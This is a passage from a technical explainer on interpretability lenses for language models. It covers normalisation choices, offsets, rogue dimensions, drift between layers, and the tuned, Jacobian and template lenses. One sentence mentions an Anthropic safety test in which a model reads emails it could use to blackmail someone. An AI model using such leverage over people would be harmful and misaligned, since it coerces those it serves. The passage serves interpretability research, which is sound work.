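|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.63 | 1.26 | B | 65% |
| (4, 1) | 2.53 | 1.26 | A | 78% |

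A plot that leaves out the gain therefore shows a different top token for the same hidden state. Since the gain never changes, some software multiplies it into W_U in advance.

Subtracting the mean can also change the ranking. LayerNorm first turns the hidden state (1, 2) into (−1, 1). A gain of (4, 1) then gives logits of −4 for A and 1 for B, so B ranks first, whereas A ranked first with RMSNorm. No positive gain can reverse the ranking in this example, because LayerNorm always turns two coordinates into −1 and 1 in some order, but a positive gain can reverse rankings in larger hidden states. A hand-written lens therefore needs the type of normalisation that the model was trained with.

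**The offset** adds a fixed score to each token, at every layer and for every input. Its influence depends on the spread, because the division shrinks the part of the logit that comes from the hidden state and leaves the offset's part alone. Suppose the hidden state gives "Paris" a lead of 10 over "the" before the division, and the offset gives "the" a lead of 3. If these are the only two tokens, the probability of "Paris" is:

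| Spread | Without the offset | With the offset |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 88% |
| 5 | 88% | 27% |
| 36 | 57% | 6% |

With the offset, the top token changes from "Paris" to "the" as the spread grows, although the hidden state's preference for "Paris" hasn't changed.

### GPT-2's offset favours common words

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) multiplied the offset in GPT-2 by W_U to get its score for each token, then compared these scores with how often each token occurs in the training text. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.78.

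They also ran the models on 5,000 texts, averaged all the predictions and measured the KL divergence between that average and the word frequencies of the training text. They then repeated this without the offset.

| Model | With the offset | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The offset makes common words much more likely in the small model but has little effect on them in the two largest models. Kobayashi and colleagues do not determine why. They measured only the final output, so the offset could still have a larger effect in the early layers of the large models.

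In GPT-2 Small, the offset strongly affects token ranks at layer 0. Its scores have a correlation of 0.656 with the logarithm of token frequency. Over 60 prompts, the token that the model eventually ranks first has a median rank of 43 out of 50,257 at layer 0 under the logit lens. Subtracting the offset's scores moves that median to 910. Much of the first layer's apparent success at finding the answer therefore comes from a constant that would favour the same common tokens after any prompt.

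A lens needs to include the offset to show what the model would output if the later layers added nothing, because the model adds the offset before making a prediction. Leaving it out is better for finding out what a particular hidden state contributes. Plotting the answer's rank under the offset alone, as a flat line beside the usual curve, lets readers see how much of the rank is due to the offset rather than the hidden state.

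Lens plots of a model before and after fine-tuning can differ partly because the offset has changed. After Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on machine-learning abstracts, the offset's correlation with word frequency in the abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62, and its correlation with frequency in the original training text fell from 0.78 to 0.73.

The output bias that some models add after the unembedding also gives each token a fixed score. BERT has both this bias and a LayerNorm offset. In the base model, the divergence from word frequencies rose from 0.20 to 0.39 when the LayerNorm offset was removed, but only to 0.23 when the output bias was removed.

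### A few very large coordinates

Some coordinates of a hidden state can be far larger than the rest, and these dominate the spread of its values. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel call them rogue dimensions and show that they also dominate common measures of how similar two hidden states are.

GPT-2 Small has 768 values in each hidden state. Suppose that 767 of them have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the last one is 1,000. The standard deviation of the whole hidden state is then about 36, so LayerNorm divides the ordinary values by 36 instead of 1. A lead of 10 for "Paris" shrinks to 0.28, as in the bottom row of the table above, and the offset determines which token ranks first.

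After the division, the large value is about 27.7, close to the square root of 767, which is the maximum for any coordinate. If its gain isn't close to zero, it also raises the logits of the same tokens and lowers the logits of the same others wherever it appears.

Large coordinates are unevenly distributed across layers. Belrose and colleagues found that layer 4 of Pythia 12B introduces two coordinates that dominate the variation among hidden states. If a large coordinate appears at one layer and disappears at another, the logit lens may show probability suddenly spreading across more tokens at the first layer and suddenly concentrating on one token at the second, even if the other coordinates barely change. Separately, the other coordinates also drift with depth.

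Timkey and van Schijndel also found that rogue dimensions respond especially to full stops and to the first position in the text. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, hidden states at the first position had an average cosine similarity above 0.99, whatever the token, compared with 0.623 at other positions. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way.) The first column of a GPT-2 heatmap may therefore look much the same for any first word, so it is usually best to leave it out or mark it.

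Deleting the large coordinates is risky because the model evidently uses them. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing just one severely damaged a model's performance. A better option is to plot the spread of each hidden state next to the heatmap. If the probabilities jump at the same layer as the spread, the jump in probabilities may come from dividing by the spread.

### Why vectors close to zero give the same tokens

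Researchers also apply the logit lens to vectors other than hidden states, such as the output of a single layer or the difference between two runs. These vectors can be very short, and short vectors from unrelated sources often give the same list of tokens.

Katz, Belinkov and colleagues (2024) encountered this in *Backward Lens* when they applied the lens to gradients, which describe how a training step would change a model's weights. In one example, they computed the step that would make GPT-2 Medium answer "Paris" to the prompt "Lionel Messi plays for", then read many pieces of the gradient at layer 14. The long pieces gave "Paris", but the shortest ones gave a comma, "the" and "and", which are also the top tokens for a vector of zeros.

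For the zero vector (h = 0), the first sum in the formula is zero and only the offset's scores remain. In GPT-2 these scores are higher for common tokens, which is why the list starts with a comma and "the".

It is less obvious why a short vector should behave like a zero vector, because division by the spread ought to bring any vector up to standard size. The likely cause is a small constant that software adds to avoid dividing by zero. GPT-2 computes s as the square root of the variance plus 0.00001. For an ordinary hidden state the constant makes no difference, but for a very short vector it is much larger than the variance. GPT-2 Medium has 1,024 values per vector, so if their mean is close to zero, the vector's length determines how much of the standard size it reaches:

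| Length of the vector | Share of standard size | Top tokens in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1.212 | nearly 100% | Paris, Paris, Marse |
| 0.297 | 95% | Paris, Paris, Copenhagen |
| 0.033 | 31% | ufact, Gerr, sheriff |
| 0.001 | 1% | comma, the, and |
| 0 | 0% | comma, the, and |

The vector in the third row contains information about the answer, even though the row looks like noise. The vector points away from "Paris", which comes last in its ranking.

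Short vectors can fill whole regions of a heatmap with words. At the last layer, the gradient vectors that Katz and colleagues plotted are exactly zero at every position except the final one. Their plots show the least probable token in those cells, so fragments like "VIDIA" appear there but mean nothing. They coloured the cells by vector length, which lets readers discount those cells. They also tried scaling every vector to the same length before applying the lens, and more cells then showed "Paris" or related words. Scaling works for any vector that isn't exactly zero, but it makes a vector with almost no influence look as important as one with a lot, so the plot should still show the original lengths.

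In a model with RMSNorm and no output bias, a zero vector gives every token a logit of 0. All the probabilities are then equal, so the top ten tokens depend on how the software breaks ties.

### Papers normalise in different ways

Belrose and colleagues and Katz and colleagues both include the model's final LayerNorm, with its gain and offset, in their formulas for the logit lens, but other accounts differ.

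The original plots in *interpreting GPT* use activations taken "after layer norm, but before the learned point-wise transformation", which means after the division but before the gain and offset. The post then describes multiplying these activations by the unembedding. As described, this method leaves out GPT-2's fixed preference for common words, which most later logit-lens plots of the same model include, and gives every coordinate the same gain. A later plot of the same text could therefore show different tokens even if neither plot contains a mistake.

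*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, gives the logit lens as W_U h, without normalisation. Its formula for the tuned lens also omits normalisation, but its formula for the Jacobian lens includes it, so a reader might think that the Jacobian lens adds this step. In the example above with a gain of (4, 1), the logit-lens formula as printed wrongly ranks B first, because it uses the raw hidden state. The probabilities will also depend on the length of the hidden state, so a layer that doubles every value will seem to make the model more confident, although doubling has no effect when the normalisation is included.

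The letter-counting study *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* applies "the corresponding normalization" to any vector that hasn't yet been normalised. Each layer has one normalisation before attention and another before the MLP, and the study reads hidden states at these two points. The phrase most naturally means the normalisation at each point, with its own gain, rather than the final one.

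This could affect the main result, which is that the last layers suppress the correct count. In Qwen2.5-3B, the study attributes about 4 percentage points of suppression to the second-to-last MLP, 9 to the last layer's attention and 8 to the last MLP. It gets these figures by comparing readings before and after each part. If each reading uses a different gain, every comparison mixes the part's effect with the change in gain.

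The software may have removed the problem. The study uses TransformerLens, a library that by default multiplies each normalisation's gain into the weights that follow it. Every normalisation then performs the same calculation, and W_U already contains the final gain. If the study loaded its models with the default settings, its readings match the ordinary logit lens. The description doesn't settle whether they match, but repeating the analysis with the final normalisation at every point would.

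Researchers can avoid the ambiguity by stating in one sentence of the methods section which normalisation they used, whether they included its gain and offset, and whether the software had folded these into W_U.

### Normalising the last layer twice

For models such as GPT-2 and Llama, the last entry in the Hugging Face list of hidden states is already normalised. Applying the logit lens to every entry therefore normalises the last one twice, which directly affects only the top row of the plot.

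Applying RMSNorm twice also applies its gain twice, so the token ranking depends on the square of the gain. Suppose the hidden state is (1, 2), the gain is (1.5, 1), and the logits for tokens A and B are the first and second coordinates after normalisation. One pass gives logits of 0.95 for A and 1.26 for B. A second pass gives 1.27 and 1.13, so A now ranks first. If all the gains are equal, the second pass changes nothing, so code with this bug can work on one model and fail on another. With LayerNorm, the second pass also distorts the offset.

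The bug is easy to mistake for a finding because it produces a change between the last two rows, where researchers look for late corrections or suppression. If a KL plot uses the faulty top row as the final output, every value in the plot is wrong.

The letter-counting study's rule, which is to check whether a vector has already been normalised, prevents the last entry from being normalised twice. Skipping the second normalisation for that entry also works. Model classes and library versions can differ, so Okada and colleagues' check against the model's own logits is still worthwhile.

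### Models that normalise the residual stream itself

Most current language models are "pre-LN". Each layer takes a normalised copy of the residual stream as input and adds its output to the original, so the stream remains a plain sum. Post-LN models, including BERT and the original 2017 transformer, normalise the stream itself after each addition. The hidden state then can't be written as an earlier one plus later additions, so the usual derivation of the logit lens fails. Belrose and colleagues note that both the logit lens and their tuned lens are mainly meant for pre-LN models.

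Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out a version for Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine whose network has 15 post-LN layers. Each layer normalises twice, once after attention and once after the feed-forward part (the MLP). To read the network after ten layers, they:

1. set the attention and feed-forward outputs of the last five layers to zero
2. keep the ten normalisations in those layers, with their gains
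3. recalculate the mean and spread at each of them from the shortened computation
4. drop the offsets of those ten normalisations
5. pass the result for all 64 squares to the part of the network that chooses a move.

They keep the gains because anything the early layers write goes through all of them in a normal run. If one coordinate had a gain of 1.5 at each of the ten steps and another had a gain of 1, the first coordinate's weight relative to the second would grow roughly 58-fold. Applying only the last normalisation would miss nearly all of this.

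The case for dropping the offsets is weaker. Sandmann and colleagues argue that later layers add offsets just as they add attention outputs, so a lens that removes the attention outputs should also remove the offsets. But the ordinary logit lens keeps the offset of the final normalisation. Keeping the offsets made little difference here, changing the share of chess puzzles solved by at most 2.7 percentage points at any layer.

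The resulting moves make sense as chess. In a tournament between versions of the network read at different depths, the rating rose from 351 at the input to 1,670 one layer before the end and 2,268 for the full network. A mostly noisy readout would be unlikely to produce this increase.

Sandmann and colleagues' main finding is that the network often has the right move at a middle layer and then plays another. A faulty readout could produce such a result, but for most of these puzzles the finding doesn't depend on how one treats the earlier normalisations. 63.4% of them are still solved after the last layer's attention part, when only the last feed-forward part and one normalisation remain, so the special procedure is almost the same as the ordinary logit lens.

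## What the model's own unembedding assumes about earlier layers

Even with the right normalisation, the logit lens multiplies the result by W_U. Training fits W_U to the last hidden state, the only one the model converts into logits. Using the same matrix on an earlier layer assumes that a direction in the residual stream stands for the same token at every depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* expresses this assumption by treating the logit lens as the special case of the Jacobian lens in which J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

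Hidden states have the same number of coordinates at every layer, but nothing forces the layers to use those coordinates in the same way.

### How a rotation can look like a change of mind

Take a model with two coordinates and two tokens. In W_U, the direction of "Paris" is (1, 0) and the direction of "the" is (0, 1). At layer 10, the model stores (0, 5) if the answer is going to be "Paris" and (−5, 0) if it is going to be "the". Layer 11 then gives both vectors a quarter-turn clockwise, by adding (5, −5) to the first and (5, 5) to the second. Leaving out the normalisation, which doesn't affect the ranking here, the logit lens gives:

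| Final answer | Layer | Hidden state | Logit of "Paris" | Logit of "the" | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 10 | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | the |
| Paris | 11 | (5, 0) | 5 | 0 | Paris |
| the | 10 | (−5, 0) | −5 | 0 | the |
| the | 11 | (0, 5) | 0 | 5 | the |

For the first prompt, the heatmap shows "the" with a probability of 99% at layer 10 and "Paris" with 99% at layer 11. Layer 11 changed only the format of information already present at layer 10, although the heatmap makes it look as if the model first computed the answer at layer 11. The hidden states for the two prompts were as far apart at layer 10 as at layer 11, and a simple classifier could have told them apart at layer 10.

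Plotting ranks, log-odds, entropy or KL divergence instead of the top token doesn't help, because all of these are computed from the same logits, which already contain the error.

*interpreting GPT* uses residual connections and weight decay to explain why a model might avoid such rotations. Its arguments don't rule them out, and some models turned out to be much harder to read than GPT-2.

### GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT

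Most of the standard measurements come from the 2023 paper by Belrose and colleagues. In that paper, the logit lens fails most clearly on GPT-Neo-2.7B, a 32-layer model. On an excerpt from the abstract of "Attention Is All You Need", the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. The tuned lens did give some from those earlier layers on the same text, so their hidden states contained usable information that W_U didn't decode.

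The logit lens failed in another way on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and OPT-125M, a small model from Meta. In more than half of their layers, the top token was often the input token. In a logit-lens heatmap, the column for "capital" might therefore show "capital" in most layers. A reader who treats each cell as a prediction would conclude that the model is predicting a repeat of the word, when the hidden state may just still resemble the vector the model started with.

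### Bias, and whether the rows are beliefs

Belrose and colleagues also measured whether the lens favours certain tokens regardless of the text. They averaged the model's final predictions and each layer's lens predictions over many positions, then computed the KL divergence between the two averages, with the final-output average as P. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, this bias was around 4 to 5 bits, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B.

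A bias of 4 bits means that the lens gives the tokens in the model's average output about a sixteenth of their proper probability on average (geometric mean), and a bias of 5 bits means a thirty-second.

Decoding GPT-Neo's early layers with W_U consistently skews the predictions towards the wrong part of the vocabulary. A lack of information about the text can't explain a gap of this size, because a readout with no such information could output the same word frequencies in every cell and its average would be nearly right. Pythia 160M, for example, predicts much worse than Pythia 12B, yet their average predictions almost match.

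Belrose and colleagues reject reading the rows as beliefs because of this bias. A rational agent can't expect its belief to move in a known direction. If it expects to be 6% confident on average after seeing more evidence, it should be 6% confident now. Suppose the lens gives "the" an average of 2% at layer 10, while the final output gives it an average of 6%, which is also how often it occurs. Someone betting on "the" at the lens's odds would pay an average of 2 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if "the" comes next, and would gain an average of 4 cents per ticket.

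The argument counts against the idea that the rows are the beliefs of a well-calibrated agent, but it doesn't show that the model has no early guess. The model could make crude guesses and correct them in a predictable way, or the bias could come from the readout. If the later layers add (3, 0) to every hidden state, a layer-10 state of (1, 2) will end up as (4, 2). The lens ranks the second token first because it leaves out the constant that the later layers add. Belrose and colleagues discuss this possibility, and their first correction to the logit lens adds a learned constant to the hidden state at each layer.

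A lack of bias would not show that the rows are the model's beliefs. A readout that prints word frequencies in every cell has almost no bias, yet it never responds to evidence. The tuned lens is far less biased than the logit lens, but it is trained to match the model's final output.

The bias distorts comparisons between layers the most. If the lens adds 3 to the logit of "the" at layer 12 for every text, this constant cancels out when a researcher compares two prompts at layer 12, provided that their hidden states have a similar spread. But if the lens adds a different constant at layer 20, the difference between the constants remains when the researcher compares the two layers.

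### How much the coordinates drift

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the covariance of the hidden states drifts across layers. Covariance describes how much each coordinate varies across texts and which coordinates vary together. In Pythia 12B, after they removed two outlier coordinates, the covariances of two layers grew steadily less similar with the distance between the layers. The final layer often differed sharply from the ones before it, which is a particular problem for the logit lens because W_U is fitted to the final layer.

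Covariance is an indirect measure, however. If hidden states vary equally in all directions, a rotation leaves the covariance unchanged, even though it can change every token in the heatmap. A layer can also change the covariance by adding new information without moving the old information. Better evidence comes from applying a tuned-lens map to a layer it wasn't trained on. The less similar the two layers' covariances were, the more the predictions worsened, with a rank correlation of −0.78.

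Work on newer models gives similar results. In *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026) trained maps like those of the tuned lens for eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In the two 32-billion-parameter models, these maps ranked the model's final predicted token first at about 20% of positions from layer 1 onwards. The logit lens almost never did so until the last phase, which covered about 21% of the layers on average across the eight models.

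The 20% probably overstates what the model has computed by layer 1, because a fitted map can learn which word usually follows the current one, in which case the prediction comes partly from the map. It is still useful to know how late the logit lens starts to work. Lombardo and colleagues found that the last phase covers a nearly constant number of layers, however deep the model is. If the lens works only in that phase, it can read a smaller share of the layers in a deeper model.

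*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares the direction that W_U assigns to each token in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to output that token. With layers renumbered from 0 to 100, the two directions are nearly perpendicular in the first third, and their cosine similarity then rises to around 0.7 over about 20 layers. On a question that requires the model to represent Mars and then the colour red, the logit lens shows both words in the upper layers but fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58. The low similarity in the first third is harder to interpret, because the Jacobian lens also gives mostly noise there. The paper leaves open whether those layers contain anything that the model could put into words.

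In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) tracked the directions of 17 concepts, rather than tokens, in 29 base models. The concepts included formality and credibility. At each layer, he computed a concept's direction by subtracting the average hidden state for sentences without the concept from the average for sentences with it. He then compared the directions at the start and end of a range of layers where the concept stood out. Their average cosine similarity was 0.285, an angle of about 73 degrees, while noise in the estimates alone would have lowered it only to about 0.970. In 15.4% of cases, the two directions were nearly perpendicular.

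Cosine similarity can be low even when the original information hasn't moved. If a concept's direction is (1, 0) and a later layer adds 3 units of new information along the second coordinate, the direction becomes (1, 3). The similarity falls to 0.32, but the first coordinate is unchanged. Henry's measure can also understate the change, because it ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal counts as no change.

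Directions can also turn together with depth, as in the "Paris" example. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) found this in steering directions, which researchers add to hidden states to change a model's behaviour. The relations between these directions stayed much the same from layer to layer. The direction for a risk-taking persona turned less than the others and kept a similarity of 0.4 to 0.5 with itself across 14 to 16 layers. The logit lens may therefore become reliable at different depths for different concepts.

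Measures of rotation differ in what they can detect. *Representations in Motion* (2026) measures the similarity of two directions at each layer and tests whether it drops between the first and second halves of the model. If both directions rotate together, their similarity doesn't change, so this test can't show whether W_U suits the earlier layers. Showing that requires comparing the same direction at different depths.

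There is also good evidence that neighbouring layers mostly use the same format. When Belrose and colleagues removed the layers of Pythia 6.9B one at a time, only losing the first did serious damage. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) cites a study in which models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy after researchers deleted a layer or swapped two neighbouring ones. These models would probably have broken down if each layer needed its input in its own format. A quarter-turn in a single layer is therefore an extreme example, and drift is more likely to build up gradually. So neighbouring rows of a heatmap are safer to compare than distant ones, except perhaps near the last layer.

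Drift can make information show up in a logit-lens heatmap later than it arises in the model. *Mechanistic Interpretability-Guided Selective Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Centimeter-Level Flood Depth Estimation* (2026) trained a model to estimate the depth of floodwater from photographs. Under the logit lens, layers 3 to 23 gave only incoherent fragments, and numbers appeared at layer 33. But a probe could recover the depth before any words about depth appeared.

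### Input embedding or output unembedding

Besides W_U, a model needs a matrix that turns input tokens into vectors. GPT-2, GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT use the same matrix for both, which is known as tying, while Pythia uses two separate matrices. In the Hugging Face library, the setting "tie_word_embeddings" usually shows whether a model's matrices are tied.

If a model's input embedding matrix differs from its unembedding matrix W_U, a researcher can score a hidden state against either one. Scoring it against the input embeddings shows which input tokens it resembles, and scoring it against W_U shows which output tokens it would favour. The input embeddings may be more informative in early layers, where the residual stream is still close to the input, but the resulting scores aren't predictions and the plot shouldn't label them as predictions.

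A tied model uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the lens can't distinguish a token the model has just received from one it is about to predict. This may be why the lens so often returns the input token on BLOOM and OPT-125M. Tying alone isn't enough to produce the effect, since GPT-2 is also tied and the input token usually disappears from the top of its plots after the first layer.

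A tied unembedding matrix doesn't always rank the input token first, even before the first layer. If token A has the vector (10, 1) and token B has (12, −1), the vector for A scores 101 against itself and 119 against B. B ranks first because the two vectors share a large component, which is larger in B. Normalisation can change this ranking, but it isn't designed to remove shared components.

### Keeping the last layer in the readout

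In 2021, nostalgebraist tried the lens on more models, including GPT-Neo, and added a variant that keeps the model's last layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h + F(h)))

Here F(h) is what the last layer adds when given h as input. An update to *interpreting GPT* says the variant "dramatically helps" with some models, but Belrose and colleagues call it only partially successful. Their GPT-Neo results show both the failure before layer 21 and the bias of 4 to 5 bits even with the last layer included.

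The "Paris" example shows why keeping the last layer might work only some of the time. If layer 11 is the last layer, keeping it turns (0, 5) into (5, 0), and the readout correctly gives "Paris" at layer 10. If the rotation happens earlier, the last layer is given a vector in a format it never receives in a normal run, and its output may be meaningless.

Keeping the last layer in the readout also changes what a cell represents. The word in one column may come from another column's hidden state through the last layer's attention, and the MLP may add something that neither hidden state contained. Researchers who use this readout should say so, because its results aren't comparable with those of an ordinary logit lens. Belrose and colleagues kept the last layer for GPT-Neo but left it out for GPT-2, OPT and Pythia, so their GPT-Neo curves use a different readout from the rest.

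Anthropic's researchers made the opposite choice for the Jacobian lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5, stopping one layer before the end because including the last layer sometimes added noise. They suggest that this layer mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next token and carries less meaning. Someone who wants to know what the model will say next has more reason to keep the last layer than someone looking for intermediate concepts.

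### Before or after attention

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* reads the residual stream between attention and the MLP, which gives two rows per layer. When these rows are used to judge which part of the layer caused a change, drift can make the wrong part look responsible. Suppose attention copies the answer from an earlier position and writes it as (0, 5), and the MLP then turns this into (5, 0). The lens shows "the" after attention and "Paris" after the MLP, so the MLP appears to have recalled the fact when it only converted what attention had copied.

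In some models, including Pythia, attention and the MLP run in parallel on the same input. A researcher can add the attention output to the residual stream and apply the lens to the sum, but no part of the model receives that vector. Stating where each row comes from is also useful when attention and the MLP run in sequence, because "layer 20" can mean the state before attention, after attention or after the MLP.

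### Why related tokens rise together

The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, but each hidden state has only 1,600 values. At most 1,600 directions can be perpendicular to one another, so the unembedding directions of many tokens have to overlap. A hidden state that points in one token's direction also raises the logits of tokens with similar directions.

Take three tokens with directions of length 1: "shark" at (1, 0), "whale" at (0.6, 0.8) and "fish" halfway between them, at about (0.89, 0.45). Without normalisation, their logits are:

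| What the hidden state contains | Hidden state | "shark" | "whale" | "fish" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units of "shark" | (10, 0) | 10 | 6 | 8.9 |
| 5 units each of "shark" and "whale" | (8, 4) | 8 | 8 | 8.9 |

In the first row, "whale" gets a logit of 6 although the model stored nothing about whales. In the second row, "fish" ranks first although the model stored only "whale" and "shark". The logit of "fish" is the same in both rows, but a heatmap would show the top token switching from "shark" to "fish".

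*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 lists of words and applied the Jacobian lens at each comma. After the word "shark", the readout already included "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them were among the top 25 tokens at some layer once the model had read the first few, including words it hadn't read yet. When the words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at a time.

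The paper interprets the related words in the top-ten list as a sign that the model represents their shared category through the words that belong to it. But the list would look much the same if the words' unembedding directions overlapped, so the list alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, ten related words aren't evidence that the model is representing ten separate concepts.

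A partial remedy is to look for a small set of token directions that add up to the hidden state. In the first row of the table, "shark" alone is enough, so "whale" and "fish" drop out. In the second, "shark" and "whale" together match the hidden state exactly, but so do 8.9 units of "fish" alone, because its direction lies exactly between theirs. With more tokens than coordinates, there are always many ways to build the same vector, so this method shortens the list without making it unique.

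### Concepts that have no token of their own

The Jacobian lens and the logit lens can show only tokens from the same vocabulary. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model reads emails it could use to blackmail someone. The Jacobian lens shows the fragments "black" and "ext" at one position, and a reader has to guess that "black" is the start of "blackmail" and not a colour. On a question whose unstated intermediate step is photosynthesis, the closest token it shows is "phot".

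*Silent Dissent* uses a common workaround. It represents a name by the first token of each main word, leaving out words like "University", and records the best rank among those tokens. If two names in the same question share a token, the study discards it. Names with several words get more chances to rank highly by luck, so the study subtracts the rate at which an unrelated control name appears.

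The concepts a single token can express also depend on the model's language mix. *Towards surfacing model algorithms with meta-tokens* (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to Qwen 3.6-27B and found that the tokens describing what the model was doing were often Chinese. It suggests that Chinese tokens pack more meaning into each character, so more concepts have their own token. The language of a token in the heatmap may therefore partly reflect which words the vocabulary contains.

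For longer words, Anthropic's researchers propose a template lens. They chose about 12,700 common words and asked Claude to write short passages for each, ending just before the word would naturally appear and never using it. They ran the model on these passages and averaged the hidden states at the last position. The direction for a word w at a given layer is

t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (μ_w − μ)

Here μ_w is the average for that word, μ is the average over all words, and Σ is the covariance of the hidden states. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to directions that vary a lot, and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable. The method scores each hidden state against the directions for its own layer. It doesn't use W_U, so it doesn't assume that the layers share coordinates.

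The template lens found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words. On 126 questions whose intermediate concepts were one to four tokens long, it did about equally well at every length, whereas the Jacobian lens got much worse as the words got longer. But the template lens sometimes skips the intermediate steps and shows the final answer in early layers. Some irrelevant words appear repeatedly, and at the final layer the model's actual next word was in the lens's top ten only 67% of the time. The lens also needs a few hundred runs of the model for every word, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

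The lens may not show a concept even when its name is a single token. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared the direction that marks texts about a mathematical concept with the direction that most strongly makes the model write the concept's name. The naming directions came from the Jacobian lens, which already corrects for drift between layers. For concepts with one-token names, the median cosine similarity was 0.02 in a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.01 in a 32-billion-parameter one, about what two unrelated directions would give. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09. A model can therefore process a text about mathematical rings or fields without its hidden states pointing towards either word.

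## What fitted projections add to the picture

The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens can both correct for drift because they use a separate matrix for each layer. But researchers obtain the two sets of matrices in very different ways, so the lenses can produce conflicting readouts of the same hidden states.

### How to fit a tuned lens

At layer l, the tuned lens computes

softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l))

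Here h is the hidden state, A_l is a square matrix that can rotate and stretch the hidden state into the last layer's coordinates, and b_l is a vector of constants that represents what the later layers add on average. In the earlier "Paris" example, layer 11 gives every vector a quarter-turn, so the right matrix has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0). It turns (0, 5) into (5, 0), so the lens already ranks "Paris" first at layer 10.

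Belrose and colleagues fit the matrices and constants in four steps:

1. Start with the identity matrix and constants of zero, which makes the lens identical to the logit lens.
2. Run the model on ordinary text, recording its hidden states and its final output.
3. Compute the KL divergence between the final output and the lens's output, with the final output as P.
4. Adjust A_l and b_l to reduce the divergence, without changing the model, and repeat.

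They repeated this 250 times with 262,144 tokens each time, or about 66 million in total. Where possible, the text came from the validation set of the model's original training data. Fitting all the layers of a model took less than an hour on a machine with eight A40 graphics processors. A lens fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model based on LLaMA, as one fitted to Vicuna itself.

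The lens is trained to match the model's own output rather than the actual next word, so learning facts the model hasn't learned doesn't lower its loss. Predicting what the later layers will compute can. For example, if an early hidden state shows only that the answer will be a colour, the lens can raise the probability of common colours.

### How to compute a Jacobian lens

Researchers build the Jacobian lens without a training target, by measuring how a tiny change to a hidden state would affect the final hidden states. A Jacobian is a table of these effects. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output coordinate i per unit of change in input coordinate j.

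A change at position t can affect the final hidden state at t and, through attention, at every later position. Each pair of positions in each text therefore has its own Jacobian. The lens averages them:

J_l = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t over texts, positions t, and positions t′ ≥ t

The readout is softmax(W_U norm(J_l h)), which is the same as the logit lens when J_l is the identity matrix. J_l has no constant term, so this lens leaves out whatever the later layers add regardless of the hidden state.

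For *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's researchers fitted their lens by averaging across 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, sampled from pretraining-like data. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each text requires one forward pass and one backward pass per coordinate. With 2,560 coordinates and 1,000 texts, that makes 2.56 million backward passes, although software can run many at once. Far fewer texts may be enough, since on Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lens fitted on only ten texts found more intermediate concepts than either the logit lens or the tuned lens.

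The published code differs from the formula in ways that a replication could miss. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, it sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and it skips the first 16 positions of each text because their hidden states are atypical. Summing gives early positions more weight than averaging separately for each position would, because more positions follow them. In a 128-token text, position 17 has 111 positions after it, while position 127 has one.

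### What survives the averaging

An average Jacobian need not resemble the Jacobian for any particular text. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that its effect on a direction in the residual stream is the product of three numbers:

size of the average effect = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

The first, a, is the typical size of the effect for a single text and a single later position. ρ_τ measures how consistent the effect is across later positions, and ρ_c how consistent it is across texts. Both run from 0 to 1.

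Suppose a small push along some direction raises the logit of "yes" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. The direction affects the logit in every text, but ρ_c is 0, so the lens doesn't show it. A word's absence from a Jacobian-lens plot is therefore weak evidence that the model isn't using the concept.

The lens averages over all later positions, but the effects are spread very unevenly. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that a small share of position pairs in Qwen3-8B accounted for most of the total effect. Many of these pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour, while some involved a few positions that influenced, or depended on, many others.

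They then built lenses from selected pairs and counted the grid cells in which a known intermediate concept reached the top ten. The full lens averaged 18.7 cells, and a lens built from the strongest 20% of pairs averaged 22.1. A lens built only from each position's effect on itself averaged 17.1, although such pairs make up 128 of the 8,256 in a 128-token text. In this model, each position's effect on itself can account for most of what the lens shows.

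### Predicting the output or reading the state

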